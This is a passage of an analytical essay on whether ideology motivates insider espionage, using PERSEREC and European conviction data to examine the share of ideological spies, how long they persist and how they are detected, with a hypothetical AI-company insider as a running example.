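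5. So the boost to self-esteem is the real motive, and the ideology is a vehicle for it.

Irvin compares the spy to a driver who speeds because he wants to arrive sooner or enjoys the risk, not because he has a car. He allows a possible exception for coercion, since a blackmailed spy gets no boost to his self-esteem.

The first premise may be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If Abujihaad chose militant Islam because it suited what he already believed, then those earlier beliefs motivated him. The second premise also seems plausible, but a person feels righteous only if they think they have done right. A doctor may enjoy feeling useful after curing a patient without having treated the patient to get that feeling.

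Charney's evidence for the third premise is thin. According to Herbig, he drew his account of failure from clinical interviews with three spies, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, all of whom wanted money. They are a poor sample for conclusions about people who act for a cause. The definition also makes the claim hard to test. Irvin accepts that outsiders may not recognise what the spy experiences as failure, so an apparently successful and contented spy would not count against the theory.

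The fourth premise shows only that ideology is not sufficient. The same reasoning would rule out a sense of failure as a motive, because disappointment is far more common than espionage. Irvin raises this problem himself when he asks why so few of the many clearance holders with bruised self-esteem turn to spying. Most causes of human behaviour work only in combination with others, so ideology can contribute to espionage even if it is never enough to produce it alone.

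The conclusion therefore has little support. A need for self-esteem might explain why Abujihaad did something dramatic, but not why he did it for jihadist publishers, when the Soviet Union's successors, a newspaper or a promotion board could also have made him feel important. In Irvin's comparison, the belief is more like the driver's destination than his car. Even when a person has several motives, a belief plays a part if the person would have acted differently without it.

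Irvin is right to warn against taking a spy's account at face value. Herbig finds that people who betray secrets very often say they were helping someone, whether a country, a lover or a journalist, and she suggests that people are more comfortable thinking of themselves as helping than as betraying. Some people probably decide to spy first and find a cause afterwards, so researchers need a way to tell them from people who spied because they believed in a cause.

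### Tests for coding a case

Someone coding cases for a database could ask four questions. Did the insider refuse payment? Did they choose the recipient by creed? Did they hold the view before they had any grievance? Is there evidence of the belief from the time of the act, and not only from after the arrest? The three cases give these answers:

| | Kadish | Abujihaad | Laatsch |
|---|---|---|---|
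| Refused payment | Says he neither asked for nor received anything | No known payment; he was the publishers' customer | No; he asked for citizenship |
| Chose recipient by creed | No sign of it | Yes | Partly; he wanted a friendly government |
| Held the view before any grievance | Attachment from childhood; no known grievance | No known grievance | Unclear; his belief and his complaint are hard to separate |
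| Evidence from the time | None public | Emails to the publishers | Email of March 2025 |

Payment is the easiest evidence of motive to misread. Of the 94 people in Herbig's data who received nothing, 46 went unpaid because the authorities intercepted them before they could pass any information. Only 24 went unpaid because they acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek money. A coder therefore has to know whether the insider turned down an offer of payment. Even a refusal rules out only greed, since a patriot like Kadish may refuse money as readily as a revolutionary. Some believers also accept money, perhaps for expenses or because a handler insists on paying to gain a hold over them. Leakers and saboteurs usually receive no offer of payment to refuse.

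The choice of recipient is more informative, but only for volunteers, because recruits deal with whoever approached them. A volunteer may be mistaken about who the recipient is, as Laatsch was, so the coder should record whom the insider believed they were helping. The test also fails when belief and ancestry both favour the same recipient, as they would for a Chinese-born communist who helped Beijing. It doesn't apply to saboteurs, who need no recipient. If a cause has no state or organisation behind it, its supporters may have to choose a recipient for what it can do and overlook what it believes.

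Asking whether the belief or the grievance came first helps identify disgruntled employees who use a cause as an excuse, but it can misclassify sincere converts. If Dana loses her project in March, starts reading about the ownership of AI in April and is a committed opponent of private control by the autumn, her belief may be the reason she takes the weights in December. If somebody holds a radical view for twenty years but acts on it only after a bad performance review, an investigator using the same test could mistake revenge for ideology.

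Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime because spies tend to view their past intentions generously once caught. She admits that for some people, later justifications are the only evidence available. Kadish made his statement more than twenty years after his last delivery, when he needed to persuade a judge. But insiders who fear discovery have good reason not to write down their beliefs, so a lack of early evidence doesn't prove that they had none.

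Insiders may also tailor what they write at the time to their readers. In 2000 Robert Hanssen, who had taken Moscow's money for years, told his Russian handlers that he had proved "inveterately loyal" while complaining that they had not answered his signal. He wanted them to resume contact. Laatsch's email about values was likewise an offer he hoped a government would accept. A diary, or messages to friends who knew nothing of the plan, would be better evidence of motive than either.

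## How often ideology appears in recorded cases

In the main American studies of people who betrayed secrets, money is the most common motive, and ideology or the wider category of divided loyalties usually comes second. The gap depends a great deal on how researchers count. For Americans who began spying since 1990, the same records can give a figure for divided loyalties from 13% to 45%.

### Strong motives in the PERSEREC database

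When published sources lacked a detail, PERSEREC's researchers looked for it in the classified files of several federal agencies. Coders then used a detailed codebook to assign each person one or more motives. If a person had several, the coders decided which was primary, working from written sources without interviewing the spies.

Herbig calls a motive strong if it was a person's only motive or the first among several. Each of the 209 people therefore has exactly one strong motive:

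| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

In Herbig's percentages, money went from 44% of people in the early Cold War to 63% in the 1980s and 37% since 1990. Divided loyalties went from 22% to 18% and then to 35%. (The last figure is closer to 36%, but she adds two numbers that she has already rounded.)

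Since 1990, the two motives have been almost level. Money leads divided loyalties by 25 to 24, so moving one person from money to divided loyalties would reverse their order. Coders could easily disagree about a case, because 33 of these 49 people had more than one motive and a coder had to choose between them. One of the 33 is Tai Shen Kuo, the furniture dealer who cultivated two Pentagon sources for China. Another reader of the same newspaper stories could reasonably put his loyalty to China ahead of the money.

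### Counting people and counting motives

The summary at the front of Herbig's report gives much lower figures for people who began since 1990, 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties. These are shares of motives, but they are easy to misread as shares of people because they appear in a list of facts about "the 67 Americans".

Kuo and Gregg Bergersen, the weapons analyst he paid, show the difference between counting motives and counting people. Kuo's motives were money, divided loyalties and thrills. Bergersen's were money, a wish to please Kuo, and recognition. Money is two of the six motives, or 33%, even though it motivated both men.

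The same thing happens in the full data. The 67 people who began since 1990 had 134 motives, an average of two each. Money was a motive for 37 people, which is 28% of the motives but 55% of the people. Divided loyalties was a motive for 30, which is 22% of the motives but 45% of the people. The shares of people add up to more than 100% because one person can have several motives.

Counting motives rather than people also distorts comparisons over time, because the coders found more motives per person in later cases. The average was about 1.5 for people who began before 1980, 1.7 for those who began in the 1980s and 2.0 for those who began later. Money fell from 41% of motives in the earliest group to 28% in the latest, but the share of people motivated at least partly by money fell only from 60% to 55%. That share was higher in the 1980s group, at 78%. Divided loyalties played a part for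 25% of people in the earliest group, 24% in the 1980s group and 45% in the latest.

It isn't clear why the average went up. Motives may have become more mixed, or later cases may have left more published material for coders to find motives in. If better documentation is the reason, part of the apparent rise isn't real, because some earlier spies also had divided loyalties that nobody wrote down.

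PERSEREC's 2008 edition produced a much higher figure for divided loyalties since 1990 by counting only people with a single motive. In the 2017 data, for example, 45 of the 67 people in the latest group had several motives, and excluding them removes most of those who spied chiefly for money. Of the remaining 22, nine had divided loyalties and seven wanted money. Those nine are 41% of the 22 but only 13% of the 67. The 2008 edition also had fewer recent cases, so each person affected the percentage more. Such a figure is valid as long as it isn't quoted as the share of all recent spies who acted from divided loyalties.

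Put together, the possible figures for people who began since 1990 are:

| What is counted | Divided loyalties | Money |
|---|---|---|
| People with this as their only motive, out of everyone | 9 of 67 (13%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| Share of all motives | 30 of 134 (22%) | 37 of 134 (28%) |
| People with this as their strong motive | 24 of 67 (36%) | 25 of 67 (37%) |
| People with this as their only motive, out of those with one motive | 9 of 22 (41%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
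| People with this among their motives | 30 of 67 (45%) | 37 of 67 (55%) |

For most purposes, the useful figures are the strong-motive figure (36%), which measures how often divided loyalties were the main reason, and the last row (45%), which measures how often they played any part. Few readers will need the share of motives.

### Why the share rose after 1990

Divided loyalties, meaning loyalty to another country or a cause, became a more common motive as a share of American cases in the database mainly because spying for money fell sharply. The number of people who began spying with divided loyalties as their strong motive went from 13 in the ten years of the 1980s, or 1.3 a year, to 24 in the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, or about 0.9 a year. Over the same periods, the number who began chiefly for money fell from 4.7 a year to about one.

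The end of the Soviet Union, which had been the main customer for American secrets, may be part of the explanation. The annual figures for the later period will also rise as investigators catch more of the people who began spying then. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea of a wave of ideological spying.

Herbig offers three reasons for the larger share. Travel and the internet make it easier to keep up foreign ties, and more people with such ties hold jobs with access to sensitive information. The third reason is mainly a change in which cases are recorded as espionage. Classic espionage accounts for 95% of the people who began in the 1980s but only 78% of those who began since 1990. The rest of the recent cases involve offenses such as acting as an unregistered foreign agent or breaking export laws, which the authorities increasingly treat as espionage. Since 2001, prosecutors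 have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade, perhaps because that charge requires less evidence of intent. Someone who works quietly for a foreign government probably feels some attachment to it, so this change alone could raise the share of divided loyalties.

The share of naturalised citizens in the database has also grown, from 12 of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s to 23 of the 67 who began later. Naturalised citizens have divided loyalties far more often than other spies, with 8 of the 12 in the 1980s group and 17 of the 23 in the later group. Among spies born in the United States, the share with divided loyalties rose from 10 of 62 (16%) to 13 of 44 (30%).

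If each group had kept its 1980s rate and only the mix of people had changed, about 22 of the 67 recent spies (33%) would have had divided loyalties. The coders found 45%, up from 24% in the 1980s. By this rough estimate, the larger number of naturalised citizens accounts for a little under half of the increase, which fits Herbig's warning that they are not the whole explanation.

### Separating a cause from a country

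None of these figures separates belief in a cause from attachment to a country. Of the 30 recent spies with divided loyalties, 17 were naturalised citizens, who may simply have wanted to help the country of their birth. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn took no money for spying for Cuba. Myers told the court that their aim had been "to help the Cuban people defend their revolution", which is much closer to belief in a cause.

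PERSEREC has since tried to count the two separately. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who had removed US Defense Department material without permission, whether or not it was secret. All were arrested after 19 November 1985, the date of the Stilwell commission's report, and had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case independently from public sources, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve. This procedure is more careful than that of most spy research, although two coders who read the same inaccurate news story will make the same mistake.

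They found at least one motive for 79 of the 83 people:

| Motive | People |
|---|---|
| Money | 40 |
| Ideology | 25 |
| Revenge | 13 |
| Career | 13 |
| Excitement | 11 |
| Divided loyalty | 9 |
| Ingratiation | 9 |
| Blackmail | 5 |
| Honeytrap (a lover working for the other side) | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

Here the researchers counted people, so the figures are easy to interpret. Money was a motive for 51% of the 79 people and ideology for 32%. About half had only one motive. For four people the motive changed over time, which a single label for a spy's whole career would hide. One of them began out of revenge, felt that he had got it, and carried on for the money.

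Jaros and colleagues use "divided loyalty" only for people torn between two countries. Their example is Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who was proud of the money he had saved the company but also wanted to help China. Their codebook defines ideology as wanting to further a belief or a commitment to an issue. That includes "opposition to a U.S. Government policy or action", so it covers people who objected on grounds of conscience to one particular wrong. They cite Thomas Drake, who they say leaked classified information because he opposed domestic spying. A stricter definition that left out such objections would remove some of the 25.

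However, only three of the 83 people gave material to journalists, so leakers can't account for most of the 25 ideological cases. Sixty-three passed material, or tried to pass it, to a foreign person, organisation or government. Most of the ideological cases must therefore involve a foreign recipient.

The results are also somewhat inconsistent with Herbig's. In her recent cases, more than half of the people with divided loyalties were naturalised citizens, which suggests that attachment to a homeland is common. Jaros and colleagues found almost three times as many people loyal to an ideology as to a second country. The two samples contain different people because they cover different periods and Herbig includes cases that did not involve Defense Department property. The coders may also have classified similar cases differently, since someone born in Cuba who admires Castro's government could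 be counted as loyal to a country or to an ideology.

If the 25 and the nine do not overlap, 34 of the 79 people, or 43%, had one motive or the other. If all nine also had an ideology, the figure is 32%. In PERSEREC's older database, 31% of people across all three periods had divided loyalties as a motive. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because the later study grew out of the earlier one and includes many of the same spies.

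Commitment to a cause, in the strict sense, probably played a part in between a fifth and a third of the American cases that became public. The upper figure comes from the 25 of 79 people whom Jaros and colleagues coded under ideology, some of whom objected only to a single policy. The lower figure comes from the 13 American-born people with divided loyalties among Herbig's 67 recent cases. It is rough because it leaves out any naturalised citizens who believed in a doctrine and includes any American-born spies who were attached to another country, as Ben-Ami Kadish was to Israel.

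### Convictions in Europe

In February 2026, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) published a study of 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Sweden's security service and its signals and military intelligence agencies commissioned it. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists in the countries concerned. They concluded that the main motives were much the same as in the Cold War: economic incentives, ideology, pressure and dissatisfaction with an employer.

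Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half of the 70 received money and that their motives fit the MICE model. Neither account gives a share for ideology, and payment is a poor guide to it because believers sometimes accept money. The project's leader, Elina Elveborg Lindskog, said in an interview in Forsal.pl's *Kim są i jak działają obcy szpiedzy w Europie*, a Polish article on the study, that ideology was perhaps somewhat rarer than in the Cold War. Her example was a Latvian who contacted a group of supposed Baltic anti-fascists on the messaging service Telegram because he wanted to help Russia gather information about Latvia's security.

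Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who did not work on the study, told Science Norway that he thinks ideology matters less than money and the thrill of taking part. Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases, and he thinks it appeals less to political believers than it might, though some groups in Norway and elsewhere in Europe remain open to recruitment. If he is right, the low share of ideology is evidence about what Russia now has to offer, and much weaker evidence about people's willingness to spy for a cause. Communism once attracted spies who had no connection with Russia, and another doctrine could attract outsiders in the same way.

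As in the American data, attachment to a country makes ideological spies harder to count. *Rușii, campioni ai spionajului în Europa* (Miloșan, 2026), a Romanian commentary on the study, puts the proportion with family or identity ties to the recruiting country at 20%. Some of them may also have believed in that country's politics, so one cannot simply add them to the ideological spies or subtract them.

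The Swedish sample also includes people who were hardly insiders. The most common method was photographing anything from parliament buildings to military transports, and much of this requires no trusted access. Lindskog described "disposable" spies, some of them ordinary criminals, who do a single job for money and may not know which country they are working for. Someone who doesn't know who they are helping is unlikely to be acting for a cause. As Russia uses more people like this, ideology's share of convictions will fall even if nothing changes among the officials and engineers with real access.

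### Private companies

The American samples include few company employees. Of the 83 people Jaros and colleagues studied, 12 worked for government contractors and only three for other private employers when they began taking material. The researchers warn that their findings may not hold for the private sector. PERSEREC's larger database covers company employees no better.

Ideology is probably a rarer motive in companies than in government. A defence analyst handles documents on wars and alliances, about which many people have strong political beliefs. An employee who steals a paint formula or a customer list can usually sell it, but rarely has a cause that the theft would advance. But some companies do work that their staff regard as morally important, and an average across all industries would be a poor guide to them. The rate at a technology company therefore can't be assumed to match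 the American figure of a fifth to a third, or to be close to zero.

### Who is missing from the records

All these researchers studied spies who had been caught, or at least identified. For a spy to appear in a database, investigators have to discover them, the authorities have to let the case become public, and enough evidence has to survive for a coder to assign a motive. If ideological spies are more or less likely than others to get through any of these stages, their share of the records will differ from their share of all spies.

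The PERSEREC database has 67 people since 1990, and divided loyalties were a strong motive for 24 of them, or 36%. The true share could be quite different if people with this motive were more or less likely than the others to end up in the database. If they were half as likely, there would really have been 48 of them for every 43 others, a share of 53%. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be only 22%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it could easily lie outside this range.

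The share of ideological cases on record may be too high or too low. Leakers often act from conviction and cannot hide the leak itself, so leaks probably raise the recorded share. Volunteers who write to a foreign government may end up dealing with the FBI, as Nathan Laatsch did in 2025 after he offered documents to a friendly country. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 28 of the 83 people dealt with an undercover agent or informant at some point. Stings catch people motivated by ideology as well as those motivated by money, but they miss anyone who already has a safe way to reach a recipient. If ideological insiders go undiscovered for longer, which needs separate testing, the most recent groups will contain too few of them.

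The recent figures are certainly incomplete. Herbig added 36 people to the database between the 2008 and 2017 editions, including some who had begun long before 2008 but were discovered only afterwards. She names Marta Velazquez as one example. Future editions will presumably add people who are active now, which could change the balance of motives since 1990.

Governments also deal with some spies quietly. They may let a suspect retire, grant immunity in return for information, or accept a plea to a lesser charge so that secrets do not come out in court. PERSEREC's researchers can include someone who was never convicted if the evidence is clear, but only if they hear about the case. Their database has 21 people whose cases ended in some way other than a prison sentence at trial, including eight who defected, four who killed themselves and three who received immunity.

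The study by Jaros and colleagues counts only convictions, so it leaves out all such people. It also leaves out defectors and Edward Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013 and whom no American court has tried. Someone who believes in the other side's system may be more willing to go and live under it than someone who spies for money. If so, counting only convictions makes ideology look rarer than it is.

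FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes an earlier Swedish study, by Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson, of 62 people involved in publicly known European cases between 2010 and 2021. Courts convicted 42 of them of espionage in that period. Counting only convictions would therefore have left out about a third of these people, as well as anyone whose case was not public. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, nevertheless used court convictions for an analysis modelled on the large American studies. Using convictions reduces the number of people in the sample who were merely under suspicion, because a court has examined the evidence, but it also makes the sample depend heavily on each country's police and prosecutors.

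Estonia accounts for 19 of the 70 convictions in the 2026 study, while Germany, with a population more than sixty times as large, accounts for eight. Miloșan attributes Estonia's high count to effective counterintelligence and a policy of zero tolerance for espionage. Estonia also borders Russia and has a large Russian-speaking minority, so it may well have more spies for its size than Germany does. But the difference is too great to treat conviction counts as a measure of how much spying goes on in each country, and motives that are common in Estonia will strongly affect any European total.

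The choice of dates also affects the trend. PERSEREC's database covers people who began spying in 1947 or later, so it excludes Americans who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and during the Second World War. Among them are Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who appear on almost every list of ideological spies. A database that started in 1930 might well show ideology falling sharply after the war and then partly recovering, which would make the increase since 1990 look much less remarkable.

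The largest group missing from these studies is people who spied for the West. PERSEREC records Americans who betrayed the United States, and the countries FOI identified behind the European cases were Russia, China, Iran, Turkey and Belarus. A Soviet officer who worked for the CIA because he had come to hate communism would appear in neither. Oleg Penkovsky may have been one, although writers on intelligence disagree about his motives. Many others presumably remain secret because the agencies that ran them have no reason to name them. Those agencies also have an interest in describing their own agents as idealists and the other side's as greedy, so even a complete list would need careful coding. But if the West's agents acted from belief more often than its own traitors did, the American and European figures understate how often ideology leads people to spy.

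## Whether ideological insiders persist longer

Persistence can mean how long a betrayal lasts, or how determined the insider is to continue despite danger, payment or disappointment. If Dana copies files for a foreign laboratory for eight years and nobody suspects her, the betrayal is long but nothing has tested her determination. She would show far more determination if her company started searching bags after three months, her handler stopped answering her messages, and she carried on until a guard caught her a few weeks later, even though that betrayal would be much shorter. Researchers have figures on length, but most of the evidence on determination comes from individual cases.

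### A debt ends but a cause continues

The usual argument that believers persist longer is that someone who spies for money needs a certain sum, and once they have it, they have no reason to keep taking risks. An insider who sells files to pay for her father's operation can stop once she has paid the hospital, but if she copies them because she thinks AI research should belong to everyone, she will still have a reason to copy new files next year.

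The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a spy wants a fixed sum and will stop once he has it. Aldrich Ames meant to make a single sale for $50,000 and went on for almost nine years. Herbig names four Americans who made a million dollars or more from espionage: Ames, John Walker, Larry Wu-tai Chin and Clyde Conrad, a soldier who worked for Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Ames had the shortest career of the four. Conrad was arrested about 14 years after he began, Walker after 17 and Chin after 33. This evidence is partly circular, because a long career gives a spy more time to earn a million dollars, but all four men had enough money to stop and did not.

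Most people who spy for money never face that choice. Of the 172 people whose payments Herbig could establish, more than half received nothing and only 18 received $100,000 or more.

The argument also assumes that spies can stop when they like. But a handler wants them to continue, and their first delivery gives him evidence of a crime to use against them. According to a CIA study quoted by Herbig, good handling aims "to stabilize and reassure the spy" so that the spying lasts as long as possible. Such handling should work on spies who are in debt as well as on those motivated by ideology.

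A better point in the argument's favour is that someone who spies to pay off a debt, then stops and never attracts suspicion, will not appear in any database. The records may therefore leave out many spies who stopped once they had the money they needed, which would make spies for money look more persistent than they are.

Insiders can also be determined without believing in a cause. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, wrote to his handlers in 2000 that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and had heard nothing back, adding, "I hate silence." Later that year he pointed out that helping them now carried the death penalty, and he asked for a regular way to communicate. People disagree about whether he acted for money or ego, but hardly anyone thinks he believed in Russia's cause.

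### Career lengths in the PERSEREC data

Herbig reports how many people in each period spied for at least five years. The second row of this table leaves out the people whom the authorities intercepted before they had passed any information:

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spied for five years or more | 25 of 68 (37%) | 19 of 74 (26%) | 12 of 67 (18%) |
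| The same, among people who passed information | 25 of 62 (40%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Divided loyalties as strong motive | 15 of 68 (22%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 24 of 67 (36%) |

Over the whole period, long careers became rarer while divided loyalties became more common. These totals are compatible with almost any answer to whether believers persist longer, because they don't show how many of the people with long careers had divided loyalties. In the latest group, 30 people had divided loyalties among their motives and 12 people spied for five years or more. If all 12 were among the 30, then 40% of the people with divided loyalties had long careers and nobody else did. If none of them were, the claim that believers persist longer would be badly wrong.

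The fall in long careers also has explanations unrelated to motive, such as faster detection. In the 1980s, the authorities stopped many more people before they had passed any information, which accounts for all of the first drop, from 37% to 26%. Among people who did pass information, long careers were slightly more common in the 1980s group than in the earlier one.

Recent cases cover a wider range of offences, some of them brief, but this can explain only a little of the fall. About 52 of the 67 people in the latest group committed classic espionage. Even if all 12 people with long careers were among those 52, their share would be 23%, still lower than in either earlier group.

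Late discovery probably matters more. Someone who began in 1995 and spied for 25 years could not have appeared in a report published in 2017. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC report, covers the same 1980s group and so makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. It lists 64 people who began spying in the 1980s, of whom nine had spied for five years or more. The 2017 report lists 74, of whom 19 had. Both include 55 people with shorter careers, so the whole net increase consisted of long careers.

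Among people in the 1980s group who had passed information, the share with long careers was therefore 26% in the 2002 report and 42% in the 2017 one. The latest group's share is 25%, about the same as the 1980s group's in the 2002 report. It may also rise as investigators find more people, which could eliminate much of the apparent decline since 1990.

The late discoveries offer some support for the claim that believers last longer. In Herbig's list, nine people who began spying in the 1980s were arrested in September 2001 or later. Five of them, including Ana Montes, worked for Cuba, and three worked for China. Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador who had secretly worked for Cuba for decades, was exposed too late for the list. Cuba's best-known American agents acted from belief, so their late discovery fits the claim, but it could also mean that Cuban intelligence is good at protecting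 its agents.

### Comparing length by motive

To test whether ideological insiders persist longer, one could compare how long they spied with how long people spied for money. PERSEREC's coders recorded both motive and length of espionage, but neither Herbig and Wiskoff's report nor Herbig's breaks down length by motive. Herbig and Wiskoff compare length by sex, age, source of recruitment, agency, decade and military status. Herbig's list of all 209 people gives the dates they began spying and were arrested, but not their motives.

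The date of arrest is also an unreliable guide to when the spying stopped. Ben-Ami Kadish, the engineer who helped Israel, spied for about six years but was arrested 29 years after he began.

A direct comparison should be possible for older cases. Herbig and Wiskoff describe an appendix to Taylor and Snow's 1997 article that lists the motive and length of espionage for each of 139 spies from 1935 to 1996. The list ends too early to include the Cuban cases that came to light after 2000, which are among the most important for this question.

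Herbig's list does allow a cruder comparison, using the country a spy worked for in place of the motive. Thirteen people on the list worked for Cuba, and nine of them (69%) were arrested at least five years after they started spying. The same was true of about 30% of the other 196.

But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because 12 of the 13 were recruits, and recruits tend to last longer than volunteers. In the 2002 data, 13 of the 32 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service spied for five years or more (41%), against 13 of the 94 volunteers (14%). Professional recruiters can choose people with good access and teach them to avoid detection, whereas FBI operations catch many volunteers at the outset. Among recruits alone, the figures are nine of 12 for Cuba (75%) and roughly 33 of 74 for everyone else (about 45%).

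A gap remains, but it rests on 12 people, including three married couples whose careers were hardly independent. Some of the 12 may also have been attached to Cuba as a country rather than to its revolution. I consider this at most modest evidence that believers, or at least Cuba's agents, have longer careers than other recruits.

Jaros and colleagues found that most of their 83 cases involving Defense Department material lasted less than two years and nearly all ended within ten. Ideology was the second most common motive in their sample, after money, so even if ideological insiders tended to last longer than others, they probably seldom lasted more than ten years.

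### Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers

Kendall Myers worked for the State Department and had access to classified information. His wife Gwendolyn had no access and acted as his accomplice. Cuba recruited them both, and Herbig dates the start of their spying to 1980. The FBI arrested them in June 2009. They took no money from Cuba in those three decades, and Herbig attributes their conduct to their commitment to the Cuban revolution and the Communist government it produced.

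The couple are close to an ideal example of the claim. They had no debt to pay off and received no payments that Cuba could withhold. Kendall's retirement in 2007 also gave them an easy way out. Yet when someone working for the FBI approached him in 2009, posing as a Cuban intelligence officer, the couple agreed to meet the man. That is better evidence of determination than their 30 years of spying, because they may have felt fairly safe for much of that time.

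Belief may not be the whole explanation, however. A couple who share a secret can presumably keep it for decades more easily than someone who has to hide it at home. John Walker lacked that advantage, and his ex-wife reported him to the FBI.

Walker is still the best evidence that money can sustain a long spying career. He spied from January 1968 until May 1985, a little over 17 years. When he retired from the Navy and lost his own access, he could have stopped, much as the Myerses could have. Instead he relied on the people he had recruited, any of whom could have betrayed him. It is hard to argue that the Myerses were more determined than he was.

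Chin's career was longer than either. He began working for China in 1952 and was arrested in November 1985, the longest interval on Herbig's list. He is usually cited as a spy who got rich, but at his trial he claimed that he had wanted to bring China and the United States closer together. He had an obvious reason to say so, and the million dollars he made suggests that reconciliation wasn't his only motive. But he may also have believed it, so I don't think his 33 years are clear evidence for either side.

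### Believers who stopped

Ideological spies can lose faith in their cause. Herbig and Wiskoff describe how the Depression and the rise of fascism led some idealistic Americans in the 1930s to see the Soviet Union as the world's best hope. A few dozen of them spied for it in that decade, and several hundred Americans did so during the Second World War. Most people in the West did not yet know the extent of Stalin's purges. Those who spied because they thought they were helping to build a just society had a reason to stop when they found out, which a paid spy would not have had.

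Whittaker Chambers, the classic case, joined the Communist Party in the 1920s and later carried documents from sympathetic officials in Washington to Soviet military intelligence. He broke with the Soviets in 1938, after the purges had destroyed his faith in Communism and made him fear for his life. He hid some of the documents as protection. He eventually became one of the best-known anti-Communists in America, and seems to have been no less ideological than before.

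Elizabeth Bentley, another courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945 and offered to name the people she had worked with. She later described herself as disillusioned, but her motives were more mixed than Chambers's. Her lover, who had run the network, had died in 1943, and Soviet officers had then taken her sources from her. She also had reason to fear that another defector would expose her. Grief, resentment and fear might have made her leave even if she had still believed in Communism.

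Chambers and Bentley mainly carried other people's secrets, so they were not typical insiders. But they took similar risks for the same cause, so the way they left is still relevant. A paid spy who has had enough can simply stop, but a believer who turns against the cause may feel obliged to fight it. Herbig and Wiskoff date the decline of Soviet espionage in the United States to the defections, in the same year, of Bentley and Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Canada.

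Other believers kept going after their cause had suffered a much greater defeat. Kurt Stand and his wife Theresa Squillacote, a government lawyer, worked for East Germany, which ceased to exist in 1990. With East Germany gone, Squillacote looked for another recipient, and in 1995 she wrote to a Communist who held office in the South African government. FBI agents posing as South African intelligence officers then persuaded her to hand over classified documents. The FBI arrested the couple in October 1997.

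Belief may therefore make an insider's career less predictable rather than simply longer. It can keep someone working without pay for 30 years or outlast the state they worked for, but it can also lead them to become a witness for the other side. The cases are too few, and too skewed toward famous ones, to show which outcome is more common.

For many leakers, duration is the wrong measure of commitment because a single disclosure can achieve their aim. If Dana only wants the public to see one hidden test result, she has no reason to leak it twice. None of the seven leakers Herbig counts since 1990 went as long as five years between their first disclosure and their arrest. The gap was about six months for Chelsea Manning and about three months for Samuel Loring Morison, who sent classified photographs to a British defence publication in 1984. Edward Snowden's career as a leaker was also short,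 but he accepted exile as a consequence.

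## Whether ideological insiders are harder to detect

The usual reason for thinking ideological insiders are harder to detect is that a spy who takes no payment has no unexplained income to find. But insiders can also give themselves away by the beliefs they express, or by copying, passing on or damaging something.

Suppose Dana gives her company's model weights to a foreign laboratory for free because she thinks AI research should belong to everyone. Her bank account looks normal, but her colleagues have heard her argue for open research for years, and the company's logs show that she downloaded an enormous file on a Sunday. Another insider might take cash but hide everything else well.

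PERSEREC's reports do not compare how often or how quickly investigators catch people with different motives, so the evidence on detection has to come from payments, warning signs and individual cases.

### Money trails

Of the 94 people in Herbig's data who were paid nothing, the authorities intercepted about half before any payment, and only 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and so did not seek payment.

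One can test the belief that ideologues refuse money by comparing those 24 with the 52 people whose strong motive was divided loyalties. If all 24 belong to that group, 46% of it did not seek payment. The other 28 may have taken money, failed before anybody could pay them, or left no record either way. Payment information is missing for 37 of the 209 people in the database, and all 28 could be among them. Anywhere from none to more than half of the 52 could therefore have taken money.

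A record of no payment can also be incomplete. Ben-Ami Kadish took no money while supplying documents to Israel, but Herbig mentions hints that somebody quietly looked after him in retirement and during his prosecution.

The more visible paid spies are, the more refusing money helps an ideological insider avoid detection. Herbig's coders found reports of unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209 people. About 50 people are known to have received $10,000 or more, so signs of wealth may be fairly common among spies who are paid a lot. But 28 of the 78 people with a known payment received less than $10,000, which is seldom enough to change how someone lives.

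Jaros and colleagues found unexplained affluence in only eight of their 83 cases, although money was a motive in 40. They counted a case only if the person's legal income could not explain their standard of living, which may be why the figure is so low. They also found few signs of debt and concluded that most of the people who wanted money were greedy rather than desperate. An employer that looked for financial trouble would have missed many people who spied for money, as well as those who spied for a cause.

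Dana's refusal of payment makes her harder to detect than a spy like Aldrich Ames, who paid cash for a house on a government salary, but only slightly harder to detect than someone who received $3,000. Even Ames's spending did not lead to a quick arrest, because investigators were slow to follow the money.

### How investigators find spies

Herbig's coders recorded every method of detection that public sources mentioned. Adding up her three periods gives 258 mentions, and one person may account for several of them:

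| Method of detection | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 83 | 32% |
| Tip | 71 | 28% |
| Confession | 24 | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 19 | 7% |
| Offer to sell information | 18 | 7% |
| Other | 43 | 17% |

These figures are among the least reliable in her report. Governments protect their methods, and she warns that published accounts may be vague or doctored. Surveillance also tends to come late in an investigation, because the FBI rarely follows somebody it has no reason to suspect. A case listed under surveillance may therefore have begun with an unpublished tip.

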